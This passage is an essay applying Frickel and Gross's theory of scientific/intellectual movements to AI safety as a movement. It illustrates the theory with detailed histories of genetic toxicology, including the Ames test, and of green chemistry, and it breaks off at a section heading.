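# Scientific and Intellectual Movement Theory Applied to AI Safety

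## What the theory of scientific and intellectual movements says

A scientific/intellectual movement is an organised attempt by researchers or other thinkers to advance a new programme of work despite resistance from their colleagues. The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross coined the term in their 2005 article *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements*. They wanted to know under what social conditions such a movement is most likely to emerge, win followers and prestige, and finally reach some institutional stability. The article begins with a definition and six assumptions and ends with four propositions about what helps a movement start and succeed.

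Frickel and Gross built their theory inductively from existing case studies. They paid particular attention to failed movements, because these may have lacked something that successful ones had. The successes included Thomas Hunt Morgan's fruit-fly genetics, and the failures included psychologism, a programme in early twentieth-century German philosophy that tried to base logic on psychology. They also drew on Frickel's own research on genetic toxicology, the study of chemicals that damage genes. Most of the theory's concepts come from research on social movements, where sociologists had long asked why people with a shared grievance sometimes organise but more often do not.

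Frickel and Gross do not explain a movement's success by the correctness of its claims. *More than a Scientific Movement*, Maxim's study of green chemistry, traces this premise to the "strong programme" in the sociology of science, whose followers hold that communities establish and certify the truth of ideas through social processes. Even a good explanation of a movement's success therefore leaves open whether the movement was right. A movement warning of a danger would need much the same allies, money and recruits whether the danger was real or imaginary.

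### The definition and its six assumptions

Frickel and Gross define these movements as "collective efforts to pursue research programs or projects for thought" against resistance from others in the same scientific or intellectual community. The resistance is essential because researchers whose idea nobody opposes don't need a movement and can pursue it through ordinary science.

The assumptions behind the definition are these:

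- A movement has a more or less coherent programme for intellectual change, and its core participants consciously work towards it.
- At the outset, the practices it recommends clash with what colleagues in the field expect of good work.
- The movement is political, in the sense that its success would shift posts, attention and money from some people to others.
- It depends on organised collective action. Someone has to arrange the conferences, place the papers and find jobs for the students.
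- It lasts for a limited time.
- Movements vary in scope. Some open a neglected topic, some bring a new theory or method to old ground, and some try to redraw the boundaries of a field.

The theory assumes that movements are temporary, so even a successful one comes to an end. Frickel and Gross say a movement starts when someone announces a bold new programme. It ends when it fades away or becomes something more stable, such as a school of thought, a subfield or a discipline. The second outcome is usually called institutionalization, the point at which secure posts, training programmes, journals, societies or regulation sustain the work and its supporters no longer have to campaign for it.

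A dispute in evolutionary biology illustrates these ideas. Since the late 2000s a group of biologists and philosophers has argued for an "Extended Evolutionary Synthesis", in which organisms and their environments do more to direct evolution than the standard account of random mutation and natural selection allows. *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age* (Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller, 2025) studied the group as a movement in Frickel and Gross's sense, using interviews, conference observation and published polemics. The group's organisers launched its programme at a meeting in Altenberg, Austria, in 2008 and in an edited book two years later. When the Royal Society in London agreed to hold a meeting on the subject in 2016, critics reportedly wrote in protest that the Society might as well let advocates of homeopathy organise one.

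### The four propositions

Each proposition comes with an "other things being equal" clause, and each describes a likelihood.

Proposition 1 is that a movement "is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectual actors harbor complaints" about what they take to be the "central intellectual tendencies of the day". Grievance is part of the mechanism because breaking with the mainstream is risky, and Frickel and Gross doubt that a wish for advancement is enough to explain why anyone does it. People need to be really dissatisfied first. The philosopher Daniel Little, in Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), writes that the grievance puts possible followers in a state of psychological readiness. He also identifies a second source of grievance in the theory, the arrival of new kinds of practitioner. For example, women and African-American scholars who entered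 urban studies in the 1960s found that the received wisdom did not match their own experience.

The rest of the mechanism is that established scholars can champion a contested idea at less risk to their careers. Anyone who does so can lose grants, invitations and the good opinion of referees. A professor with a permanent post and a long list of publications can withstand these losses, while a researcher on a two-year contract may have to leave the profession. In Maxim's restatement, senior scholars have more scientific and social capital than their younger colleagues and can use it to back a contentious proposal with less danger to their reputations. They can also use it to support other people's publications, grant applications and job prospects. One of Frickel and Gross's examples is Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to Talcott Parsons, the dominant American sociologist of the time, led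 to ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods by which people make sense of social life.

The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. All fourteen researchers whom Veigl and colleagues formally interviewed were tenured professors, which they say reflects the make-up of the whole movement. Proposition 1 would predict this, but a sample of supporters cannot show whether the movement would have started without its professors. In *Who moves to the methodological edge*, Koppman and Leahey (2019) applied the same idea to research methods. They hypothesized that scholars at prestigious institutions use unconventional methods more often because high status reduces the risk. Not everyone who uses the theory reads it this way. *Meaningful public involvement*, an article on research institutions, treats such movements as "bottom-up" by definition and brings in senior staff only later, because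 the effects may not last without their support. The disagreement matters a good deal for movements that outsiders begin.

Proposition 2 is that a movement is "more likely to be successful when structural conditions provide access to key resources". Frickel and Gross use the term opportunity structure for the sum of the jobs, prestige, money, publication outlets and organisations objectively available to a movement. Money and chances to publish are the most basic of these. Members still have to teach, publish and earn a living while they campaign, so they need jobs, and in the long run they need secure academic posts from which they can train successors. A tight job market can help at the start because it creates discontent.

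Prestige, unlike jobs, depends on rivals. Only a few positions in an intellectual field can hold people's attention at once, and a group that monopolises prestige makes it harder for its competitors to survive. A movement can more easily keep its members if it offers them standing they would not otherwise have. Finally, organisations include departments, scholarly societies and informal networks. People of lower status matter more here than proposition 1 might suggest, because they run the conferences, do the editing and produce the steady, unremarkable results that make a programme look like normal science.

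Resources can also harm a movement. Leading supporters of the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis won a $7.5 million grant from the John Templeton Foundation, a private philanthropy interested in reconciling science and religion. The money paid for coordinated research and made the movement far more visible. It also gave opponents new grounds for criticism, and the biologist Jerry Coyne accused the grantees of careerism in the service of a "Templeton agenda". Proposition 2 doesn't account for this harm, so an analysis has to consider a funder's reputation separately.

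Proposition 3 is that the greater a movement's access to micromobilization contexts, "the more likely it is to be successful". Micromobilization contexts, a term from research on social movements, are local settings where members have sustained contact with possible recruits: laboratories, conferences, research retreats, and above all departments with graduate programmes. An advocate who gains an influential position in one of these places can win over the people who pass through it. Frickel and Gross's general picture suggests why contact matters even though anyone can read the papers. Joining a contested programme is a career risk, and a doctoral student is probably more willing to take it alongside an adviser who has already done so and can offer a project, a reference and support.

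Proposition 4 is that a movement's success depends on participants' work "to frame movement ideas in ways that resonate with the concerns" of people in the field. Framing means presenting ideas so that they address concerns the audience already has. Little, "unsympathetically", calls framing the movement's marketing campaign. Frickel and Gross divide it into four parts, and the evolutionary biologists provide an example of each.

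Intellectual self-concept is a thinker's sense of what kind of thinker he or she is. People want their work to fit it, so a movement has to offer them a role they would like. The Extended Evolutionary Synthesis offers the role of what Veigl and colleagues call the "polite revolutionary", and leading members criticised colleagues who attacked the mainstream too heatedly. Collective identity consists of claims about what the group stands for, in this case pluralism and openness to many disciplines, including philosophy. The origin story is about the movement's intellectual ancestors. Supporters told the interviewers about Conrad Waddington, a twentieth-century developmental biologist whose data, they said, the mainstream had explained away for years. The last element is positioning against rivals. Supporters said the standard theory had once been flexible but had become dogma. Some opponents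 replied by associating the movement with "post-truth" tendencies, and Veigl and colleagues think this label can end a debate before anyone has answered an argument.

The example shows that scientists do this kind of work knowingly. Founding members told the interviewers they had to "wise up", court journalists and hire science communicators. While the controversy continues, Veigl and colleagues decline to judge whether any of it improved the movement's chances.

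Proposition 1 concerns whether a movement emerges, while propositions 2, 3 and 4 concern whether it succeeds. Read strictly, the theory says that a movement is less likely to start without senior people who have complaints, but not that it will fail once started. Status still affects success through the other propositions, because famous scientists confer prestige, sit on hiring and grant committees, and run the laboratories where recruitment happens. A movement that starts without them therefore has to find substitutes for what they would have provided, or win them over later.

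### How these movements differ from mass movements

Frickel and Gross borrow from the sociology of protest, but they name four ways in which scientific movements differ from mass movements. Scientific movements are smaller: they may involve a few hundred people, compared with millions in a national campaign, and they have correspondingly less money and publicity. Their goals are also narrower, and most people never notice that a subfield has changed its methods. Participants have less at stake, since a dissenting scientist risks a reputation or a career, while a dissenting citizen may risk prison or death. Finally, the leaders of scientific movements tend to be the elite of their own field, whereas the leaders of mass movements have rarely belonged to the social elite.

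Frickel and Gross write that scientific movements are "rarely contentious in the same way that political activism is". The movements' tactics are mostly mundane, such as a special issue, a workshop or a new course. Frickel and Gross also mention "stealth" movements, whose members pursue change but hide the conflict by stressing continuity and cooperation with the colleagues they hope to convert. Such a movement is hard to tell from ordinary research, and the people it concerns may not notice its complaint.

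Veigl and colleagues think the line between science and politics is blurrier than this. Creationists oppose evolutionary biology, so religious media can quote biologists' own criticism of the standard theory as proof that evolution is in trouble. The risks a movement faces therefore depend partly on the public role of its field. The same is true of any movement whose subject governments and companies also fight about.

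### Conditions or mechanisms?

Little objects to the kind of explanation the theory offers. Frickel and Gross ask under what conditions movements are likely to emerge and succeed, and look for features that many movements share. Little compares this with Theda Skocpol's work on social revolutions, which compared France, Russia and China to identify conditions that together make revolution likely. A list of favourable conditions is useful, but it does not explain how one thing led to another in a particular case. Little cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who criticised similar work on protest, arguing that episodes vary a great deal and that real insight comes from the processes underlying them. Frickel and Gross themselves insist that an analyst must specify the precise mechanisms by which a field's surroundings shape a movement, but Little thinks their article does very little of this.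 He would call the result some generalisations about what helps or hinders intellectual movements, which is less than a "general theory".

This seems right, though, as Little also notes, each proposition comes with a sketch of a mechanism. Senior scholars risk less, jobs keep people in the movement, and contact recruits them. These sketches make the theory usable on a single case. Suppose a movement gained famous supporters and grew rapidly. The condition is met even if the supporters joined because the movement was already growing, in which case their support wouldn't explain the growth. The mechanism requires that they first did something that produced the growth, such as hiring or protecting students.

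Frickel was modest about the theory's practical value. In July 2014 Luke Muehlhauser was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked who outside sociology might one day use such research. Frickel replied that, as a recipe for building and sustaining collective action among experts, the theory was "still under development". Frickel thought the most likely users were academics who wanted to change the direction of their own field and who took too much comfort in the belief that the best new ideas win. Most later work had added to the theory without challenging it, partly by extending it to expertise beyond universities. Frickel wanted explicit comparisons between disciplines and countries, because even a rich case study reveals little about the wider forces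 that produce movements.

The interview also makes the theory harder to test on AI safety. At least one leader of an AI safety organisation knew the four propositions in 2014 and thought them worth discussing with their author. If people in the movement then acted on the theory, they would be partly responsible for any good fit between the theory and the movement. A single interview is weak evidence that anyone did so, but the possibility reduces the support that later events can give the theory.

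### AI safety as a case

AI safety is research and related work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. The field it most needs to persuade is machine learning, the branch of AI that produced today's language models. Machine learning programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Much of early AI safety grew up outside that field. Some of it came from the rationalist community around the website LessWrong. Effective altruism, a movement begun around 2010 whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, became a main source of money and recruits. Many people in AI safety came to it through effective altruism, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI safety community exists but its impact is uncertain*. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*,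 describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, which spreads its ideas through online forums, career programmes and policy advocacy.

AI safety plainly has the organisation of a movement in Frickel and Gross's sense, but whether it has a coherent programme depends on where one draws its boundary. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for counting all work that prevents or reduces harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. That may well be a sensible proposal about which research deserves attention, but as a description of a movement it would include people who see themselves as rivals. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds a growing schism between AI safety, which is interested in technical guarantees and long-term existential risk, and AI ethics, which is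 interested in fairness, accountability and immediate social effects. The two have different histories and institutional homes. Some critics reject the foundations of the safety programme. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up Gebru and Torres's argument that the programme's intellectual ancestry goes back to eugenics. The narrower meaning of AI safety is the workable one for movement theory, because it picks out people with a common programme and identifiable opponents.

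### What would count for and against the theory

The propositions are about probabilities, so a single awkward case does not refute them. Let E stand for the emergence of a movement and C for a complaint among high-status insiders. Proposition 1 then amounts to the following, other things being equal:

$$P(E \mid C) > P(E \mid \text{not } C)$$

A movement founded by outsiders is an instance of E without C. The inequality allows for such instances and implies only that movements emerge less often without insiders than with them. Estimating its two sides would require a large collection of programmes, including the many that never became movements, and AI safety is only one case. The history of one case can show whether the mechanisms operated, and the observations below bear on that.

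| Proposition | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. High-status complaint helps a movement emerge | Recognised machine learning researchers voiced the complaint first, and their standing protected the people who organised around it | Outsiders had a programme, staff and funds while leading machine learning researchers ignored or dismissed the complaint |
| 2. Resources help it succeed | Acceptance in machine learning rose after new jobs, grants and outlets appeared, and slowed where they vanished | Acceptance rose before the resources came, or stayed flat after they did |
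| 3. Recruitment settings help it succeed | Recruits trace their entry to sustained contact with members, and places with active groups yield more of them than similar places without | Most recruits came through solitary reading or ordinary job advertisements, and local groups made little difference |
| 4. Framing helps it succeed | Researchers who had ignored an idea took it up after its advocates restated it in terms of existing concerns | Restatement changed little, or interest rose for reasons unconnected with it |

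Some of these tests are easy to rig, even by accident. A defender of proposition 1 could reconcile it with any outsider-founded movement by dating the movement's emergence to the day the first insider joined. The six assumptions suggest a better date, the moment when a stated programme, an organised group and some opposition all existed. "High-status" is also ambiguous, because proposition 1 does not say in which field the status must lie. A celebrated physicist or an Oxford philosopher is a high-status intellectual by any ordinary standard. But the mechanism suggests that the status must lie in the field where the dissent takes place. Standing in machine learning protects a dissenter there because that is where the referees and hiring committees are, while eminence elsewhere brings publicity more than protection.

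Proposition 2 becomes circular if success is measured by funding, so the table refers to acceptance in machine learning instead. This distinction matters for AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a "parallel universe" in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the community. On a loose reading, this amply satisfies propositions 2 and 3, because resources and recruitment settings are abundant. But the movement could also grow this way without changing the field it set out to change. Frickel and Gross's term "successful" covers both outcomes, so growth in numbers and acceptance by insiders need separate scores.

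Proposition 4 faces a rival explanation. *Diary of a Doomer*, a participant's memoir, attributes other researchers' eventual interest in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, to its practical use in large language models rather than to curiosity or fear of extinction. If that is right, a change in the technology may have produced the interest that years of persuasion had not. Timing could help distinguish the two explanations. An effect of framing should appear soon after the restatement and before the methods became useful, while an effect of usefulness should appear only afterwards, and among researchers who never accepted the original complaint.

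## Genetic toxicology: senior geneticists organise against chemical mutagens

Genetic toxicology is the study of how chemicals and other outside agents damage genes, and of the danger this poses to health. A mutagen is a substance that causes such damage, or mutation. In 1941 the Edinburgh geneticist Charlotte Auerbach and the pharmacologist John Michael Robson discovered that mustard gas is a mutagen. For the next 25 years geneticists used chemical mutagens mainly as tools for studying genes. In the late 1960s a group of established geneticists began to campaign against these chemicals as a public danger. By 1976 they had a society, journals and government laboratories, and federal law addressed their concern.

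In *Chemical Consequences*, Frickel (2004) reconstructed this history from archives and interviews and called the campaign a scientists' social movement. The book appeared a year before Frickel and Gross's general theory and was one of the cases behind it, so a good fit between the two isn't independent confirmation. The case still shows the mechanisms in detail, and in a few places it fits the theory less neatly than one would expect.

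### Eighteen years of complaint without a movement

In March 1950 Joshua Lederberg, a young assistant professor at Wisconsin, wrote to Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations. Lederberg had been killing bacteria with various agents to see which damaged chromosomes. Formaldehyde, hydrogen peroxide and several other common chemicals had effects like those of radiation, and Lederberg suspected they might be an even broader hazard. Muller replied the next day and agreed that the problem needed a large effort.

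*Some Early Stirrings (1950 ff.) of Concern About Environmental Mutagens* (Lederberg, 1997) later published the letters, which also show that Lederberg and Muller wanted different things. Lederberg wanted the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to consider a big study testing industrial chemicals on mammals. Muller wanted money for mutation research in general, and thought human safety was the best argument to give funders. A colleague of Muller's who would have had to propose the project to the Council feared "a wild goose chase". Muller also disliked depending on cancer grants and complained that mutation research had become "a tail to the cancer kite". Nothing came of the exchange.

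Other attempts had similar results. In 1955 Lederberg published a warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and sent it to the chairman of a National Academy of Sciences committee on radiation, but apparently got no answer. At a Princeton conference in 1960, the pharmacologist Avram Goldstein named caffeine as a leading suspect. The microbiologist Sol Goodgal objected that there had been "too much said today on too few facts", and Lederberg answered that nothing would happen without some excitement, at least among scientists. Muller lectured to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1962, to little effect. Around 1964 Alexander Hollaender, who directed biology at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, approached chemical companies, universities and two scientific societies, but none was interested. In 1966 a panel of geneticists advising the National Institutes of Health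 (NIH) discussed the danger, and its chairman, James Crow, wrote a report that the NIH director twice declined to publish.

The complaint was that geneticists treated dangerous chemicals as mere laboratory supplies, and that the government let new chemicals onto the market without testing them for genetic damage. The critics were high-status insiders, since both Muller and Lederberg had Nobel Prizes by 1960. Yet they complained for eighteen years before a movement emerged. This is consistent with Proposition 1, under which such complaints only make a movement more likely, but something else has to explain the timing.

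Frickel argues that a lack of organisation, not a lack of knowledge, held back the critics of chemical mutagens. Geneticists already knew by about 1955 that many chemicals cause mutations, that most mutations are harmful and that recessive ones can persist for generations. Radiation research did not crowd the subject out, since the same laboratories worked on both. But geneticists formed networks around the organism they studied, such as the fruit fly or a bacterium, and few had any reason to compare chemicals across laboratories. From the mid-1960s, changes in government science gave the critics an opening. In this account, resources helped determine when the movement emerged, whereas the 2005 theory gives them a role only in a movement's success.

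### The Environmental Mutagen Society and its founders

Crow finally published the report in June 1968, in the magazine *Scientist and Citizen*. That September forty biologists met in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and decided to form a professional society. The Environmental Mutagen Society (EMS) began in the first weeks of 1969, with Hollaender as its president. It had 87 members that June and 452 a year later.

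Frickel examined the 24 people who served as officers and councillors of the Environmental Mutagen Society in August 1970. About 70 per cent were between forty and fifty-five. All the academics had tenure, and all but one were full professors. Nearly all the non-academics ran a laboratory, a branch of a federal agency or something similar. Frickel concludes that activism was less risky and more likely to succeed for people with secure posts. Mid-career geneticists led this movement, while students and young professionals were leading radical movements in planning, engineering and law in the same years.

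The mechanism behind proposition 1 predicts this, but the officers of most learned societies are senior anyway. Stronger evidence would be junior geneticists who shared the worry and kept quiet to protect their careers. The risk may also have been fairly small for everybody, since a radiation geneticist could study chemical mutagens with the same flies or bacteria and without an X-ray machine, and chemical companies often supplied samples free.

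The geneticists' standing clearly gave them access to policymaking. Several members belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, and two EMS councillors sat on a National Research Council subcommittee on mutagenicity. The society's secretary, Samuel Epstein, helped draft the original version of the Toxic Substances Control Act. This access mattered most in toxicology, which the founders also wanted to change but where most of them had no particular reputation. Frickel thinks support from senators, federal officials and the Academy did much to make toxicologists listen to them.

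### A laboratory in need of new work

Oak Ridge was the movement's main base. The Atomic Energy Commission had set up the laboratory's Biology Division in 1946 to study the effects of radiation, and under Hollaender it grew to 450 staff, more than the biology divisions of all the other national laboratories combined. In the early 1960s, however, these resources did little to support research on chemical mutagens. As Hollaender later explained, "we got paid for radiation work", and the Commission didn't much like its biologists working in other areas.

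That changed partly because money became scarce. The Commission began encouraging its laboratories to diversify, Congress restricted the Commission's appropriations in 1967, and the shortage reached Oak Ridge in 1969. Its managers had to find outside customers, and they took public anxiety about pollution as a guide to where to look. In 1961 essentially all of Oak Ridge's research was nuclear and paid for by the Commission. By 1969, 14 per cent was non-nuclear work for other sponsors, compared with less than 1 per cent at the other national laboratories. Chemical mutagens first got a secure place in the Biology Division through a programme that the National Cancer Institute began funding in 1965. The shortage helped the movement more by making a rich, well-equipped laboratory receptive to a new problem than by creating discontent, as a tight job market can.

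Oak Ridge also housed the Environmental Mutagen Information Center, which collected and indexed the scattered literature on which chemicals cause mutations. It had only four staff at first, but it gave campaigners something to show politicians, and Senator Edmund Muskie cited it as an example of the data that sensible regulation would need.

The other main resource was the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), which the government established in 1969. In late 1972 it opened a mutagenesis branch and brought in Frederick de Serres from Oak Ridge to run it. The branch did its own research, funded work at universities and coordinated the work of other federal agencies.

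The sequence of events gives proposition 2 mixed support. The cancer programme and the changes at Oak Ridge came before the society, as the proposition requires. Large-scale NIEHS funding came after the society had grown fivefold, and the campaign had helped create the demand for it. Resources and success each increased the other, so the size of the later budgets is weak evidence of what caused the growth.

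### Where the recruits met

Frickel counted the conferences, workshops, new societies and similar events that promoted the field. He found fewer than two a year between 1964 and 1968, twelve in 1969, and an average of thirteen a year from then until 1976. Some were clearly for recruitment. In the summer of 1970, about twenty senior people from industry and government agencies attended a course on mutagenicity testing at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and a longer workshop for specialists and senior technicians followed at Brown University in 1971. Of the fifteen geneticists at the 1966 meeting that led to Crow's report, seven became founding members of the EMS.

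Michael Shelby described one such career in his NIH oral history, *Shelby, Michael (2004)*. He was a technician in de Serres's laboratory at Oak Ridge, where meeting people with PhDs convinced him that he could earn one too. He worked at the information centre during and after graduate school. When he tired of that, he wrote to de Serres, who hired him at NIEHS. Personal contact also helped the movement spread abroad. According to Yagi (2025), in *Genes and Environment*, the Japanese society goes back to a 1968 genetics congress in Tokyo, where environmental chemicals emerged as a new topic. The radiation geneticist Yataro Tajima then organised a research team with the Ministry of Education, and in 1972 the team became the core of the society.

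All this agrees with proposition 3, except that the theory gives most weight to departments with graduate programmes, where an adviser can win over students. Frickel finds that the founders mostly knew each other as geneticists and through government laboratories and review committees, and that ties between teachers and students were secondary. The society also announced itself in *Science*, *Nature* and other journals and accepted anyone who applied, including non-scientists, so some early members may have joined after reading the notice rather than through personal contact.

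### From the gene pool to cancer

Crow's 1968 article "Chemical Risk to Future Generations" described two dangers. One was that large numbers of people might be exposed for years to weak mutagens, which would slowly and imperceptibly raise the human mutation rate. The other, which Crow called a "genetic emergency", was that a chemical everyone thought harmless might turn out to be a powerful mutagen after millions had used it. Crow asked for a database of chemicals, new laboratory tests, routine testing of old and new compounds, and monitoring of human populations at risk.

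Geneticists already knew all this, but other campaigners borrowed the argument, often word for word, and adapted it to their listeners. De Serres spoke to local people in Tennessee about the tragedy of genetic disease in a family. Marvin Legator of the FDA reminded readers of a heredity journal that mild mutations persist for longer than lethal ones. Meselson stressed how much scientists already understood about mutation when he wanted action, while Hollaender stressed how little they knew when he was trying to interest radiation biologists. The campaigners could even contradict one another. James Neel, a human geneticist, told the National Academy that society would have to weigh genetic damage against the benefits of technology. Epstein told an audience of toxicologists that this was probably inappropriate, because nobody could calculate the harm to later generations.

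Frickel calls one of their techniques "frame translation", which means presenting your own research as the key to another field's existing problem. For example, mutation research could help people who studied birth defects. This is close to what proposition 4 describes, and the timing is suggestive, since an old argument found a large audience soon after Crow restated it. But publications on chemical mutagens began their steep rise in 1968, so some of that research must have been under way before anyone read the article. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had also introduced the public to environmental mutagens in 1962. Framing probably helped, but it's hard to say how much.

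Frickel writes that Lederberg, Neel and Crow, who worried about the gene pool, were to varying degrees trying to rehabilitate a eugenics without racism, and that the founders as a group cared more about human genetics than about environmentalism. Their patrons cared more about cancer. By the late 1960s most scientists attributed cancer to genetic damage, often from exposure to chemicals, and in 1971 Congress greatly increased the National Cancer Institute's budget. A mutagen that caused tumours threatened living people who could vote, while damage to sperm and eggs might not show for generations. Lederberg thought the turning point was probably the recognition that mutation tests might predict cancer. Allen (2005) notes in *Chemical consequences*, a review of Frickel's book, that testimony about the gene pool gradually became rarer. By the 1980s cancer was the main reason for genetic toxicology,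 and mutation research was again secondary to cancer research.

### The Ames test

Researchers usually tested whether a chemical caused cancer by feeding it to hundreds of rats or mice. That took two years and cost about $150,000 per chemical, and there were tens of thousands of chemicals in commercial use. In the early 1970s Bruce Ames, a biochemist at Berkeley, introduced a much quicker test for mutagens. If most carcinogens work by damaging DNA, a test for mutagens should find most carcinogens.

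The test uses *Salmonella* bacteria with a defect in one gene, which leaves them unable to make histidine, a nutrient they need in order to grow. It works like this:

1. The experimenter mixes the bacteria with the chemical and an extract of rat liver. Bacteria lack many of the enzymes that process chemicals in an animal's body, and some substances become mutagenic only after this processing.
2. The mixture goes onto a plate that contains very little histidine, so the defective bacteria soon stop growing.
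3. If a new mutation happens to repair the defect in one of them, that bacterium can make its own histidine, and it multiplies into a visible colony.
4. After about two days the experimenter counts the colonies and compares them with a control plate that had no test chemical, because a few repairs happen spontaneously. A clear excess means that the chemical is a mutagen.

Commercial laboratories soon offered the test for about $200 per chemical. Ames gave the bacterial strains free to anyone who asked, and by 1976 seventy-five companies were using them.

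In 1975 Ames and co-workers published the figures that made the test's reputation. Of the chemicals that caused mutations in the bacteria, 90 per cent also caused cancer in rodents. Of the known animal carcinogens, 89 per cent caused mutations in the bacteria. Let $M$ mean that a chemical is a bacterial mutagen and $C$ that it is a rodent carcinogen. The figures are then $P(C \mid M) = 0.90$ and $P(M \mid C) = 0.89$. It is tempting to read 0.90 as the chance that any chemical with a positive result is a carcinogen, but that chance also depends on how common carcinogens are among the chemicals one tests:

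$$P(C \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(M \mid C)\,P(C) + P(M \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)}$$

Suppose the test detects 89 per cent of carcinogens and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless chemicals. If half the chemicals in the sample are carcinogens, 90 per cent of the positive results are correct. If only one in ten chemicals is a carcinogen, about half of the positive results are correct. The early validation studies favoured known carcinogens, and data on harmless chemicals were scarce because laboratories often didn't publish negative results. The test was therefore better suited to identifying possible carcinogens than to proving that a chemical causes cancer.

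Regulators used it mostly in that way. In 1976 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning organisation, asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to require labels on children's clothing containing Tris, a flame retardant that Ames and Arlene Blum had found to be mutagenic. The Commission banned the clothing in April 1977, after preliminary results from animal tests. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 had also made mutagenicity part of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) testing of new chemicals, which in Frickel's view created a formal market for the field's knowledge. The market was smaller than it might have been, because trade associations stopped the agency from requiring specific tests for most commercial chemicals, although it could require them for pesticides.

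A cheap test helped institutionalize genetic toxicology in a way the society's conferences could not have done alone. Companies could buy the test, officials could write it into guidelines, and technicians could run it without worrying about the gene pool. The field never had many university departments of its own, and its core was in federal laboratories and agencies. It became permanent because regulators kept needing the results. AI safety also deals with a hazard and develops tests for it, so regulation is a possible route to permanence alongside the universities.

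### After the theory weakened

In the mid-1980s the government's National Toxicology Program released rodent results for many chemicals that had not been part of earlier validation studies. Raymond Tennant and ten colleagues compared these results with those of four quick tests, including Ames's, and published the comparison in *Science* in 1987. The Ames test and the rodent studies agreed on only 60 to 70 per cent of the chemicals. Many carcinogens were not mutagens, and a sizeable number of mutagens caused no tumours in the animals. Combining several quick tests hardly helped, because they tended to give the same results.

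Ames had also changed his mind about the danger. The *Distillations* podcast recounts how he went from being a hero of the environmental movement to arguing that fears about chemicals were overblown. In 1990 he and Lois Gold argued that the high doses in rodent studies were themselves causing many of the tumours.

The Ames test remained in use. Laboratories everywhere knew how to run it, its results were reproducible, and there were thousands of published results to compare against. Tennant later said that people had overreacted to the 1987 paper, since none of the rival tests did any better. Scientists still accept that mutations can cause cancer, but they no longer accept that nearly every carcinogen is a mutagen, which was the reason for using the test in place of two-year rodent studies. Regulators now also use it to interpret those studies. When a chemical causes tumours in rats, a positive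 Ames test suggests that it does so by damaging DNA, which makes the tumours more worrying for humans. A negative result may lead regulators to question whether the tumours are relevant to people, unless they know of another mechanism.

This is a reason to be careful about treating institutionalization as a sign that a movement's original claims were right. Once an agency requires a test and companies have built routines around it, the test can stay in place for reasons largely unrelated to the argument that got it adopted.

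The founders did not get everything they wanted. According to *Reflections on the Origins and Evolution of Genetic Toxicology*, written for the society's fortieth anniversary, their primary goal was to measure the hereditary risk that environmental agents pose to human populations. Neither tests on bacteria nor tumour counts in rats can measure that risk. Some work on inherited damage continued in mice, in a large NIEHS programme that Shelby ran in the 1980s, much of it at Oak Ridge. But Crow had wanted human populations monitored, and cancer had displaced the concern about inherited damage behind that idea. The hope of a broad science of environmental harm faded as well. Shelby told the NIH interviewer that the field had "settled on a few tests", which never predicted as well as people had hoped, and that NIEHS now sent its chemicals to contractors for testing. Around 1999 the institute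 stopped funding the information centre, the closest thing to the database at the top of Crow's list.

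## Green chemistry: a movement started from a government agency

Green chemistry is the design of chemical products and processes that use or produce fewer hazardous substances, or none. Green chemists try to avoid making or needing a dangerous chemical, whereas the usual approach is to keep people away from it, treat the waste and clean up spills. Unlike the campaign against mutagens, which established geneticists began before winning over government agencies, green chemistry began inside an agency, the EPA, whose staff then had to win over chemists.

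### Designing out the hazard

The risk from a chemical depends on its hazard, meaning the harm it is capable of doing, and on people's exposure to it. In the simplest version:

$$\text{risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{exposure}$$

Maxim (2017) explains in *Chemists' Responsibility for the Health Impacts of Chemicals* that regulation had mostly dealt with exposure, which made risk the responsibility of manufacturers, regulators and even consumers. Green chemists work on reducing the hazard instead. If the hazard is zero, the risk is zero whatever the exposure. This approach also gives some of the responsibility to the laboratory chemist who chooses the molecule.

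Two chemists, Paul Anastas of the EPA and John Warner, turned the idea into twelve principles. Three of them, from EPA's *Basics of Green Chemistry*, give an idea of the range:

- **Maximize atom economy.** As much as possible of the starting materials should end up in the product.
- **Use safer solvents and reaction conditions.** A solvent is the liquid in which a reaction takes place, and many common ones are toxic. Chemists should do without them or choose safer ones.
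- **Design safer chemicals and products.** A product should do its job fully and have little or no toxicity.

Atom economy is easy to calculate:

$$\text{atom economy} = \frac{\text{mass of desired product}}{\text{total mass of starting materials}} \times 100\%$$

For example, manufacturers once made ethylene oxide, an ingredient of antifreeze and polyester, from ethylene, chlorine and lime. In the ideal reaction, 173 grams of starting materials give 44 grams of product, an atom economy of about 25 per cent, and the rest becomes calcium chloride and water. A later process combines ethylene with oxygen on a silver catalyst, and in the ideal reaction every atom ends up in the product. Chemists' traditional measure, yield, doesn't capture this difference. It compares the product obtained with the most the reaction could give, so the old process could have a perfect yield and still turn three-quarters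 of its ingredients into byproducts.

A chemist can improve atom economy or change a solvent with ordinary chemical knowledge. Designing a less toxic molecule also takes some knowledge of toxicology, which chemistry courses hardly taught.

### From the Pollution Prevention Act to a journal

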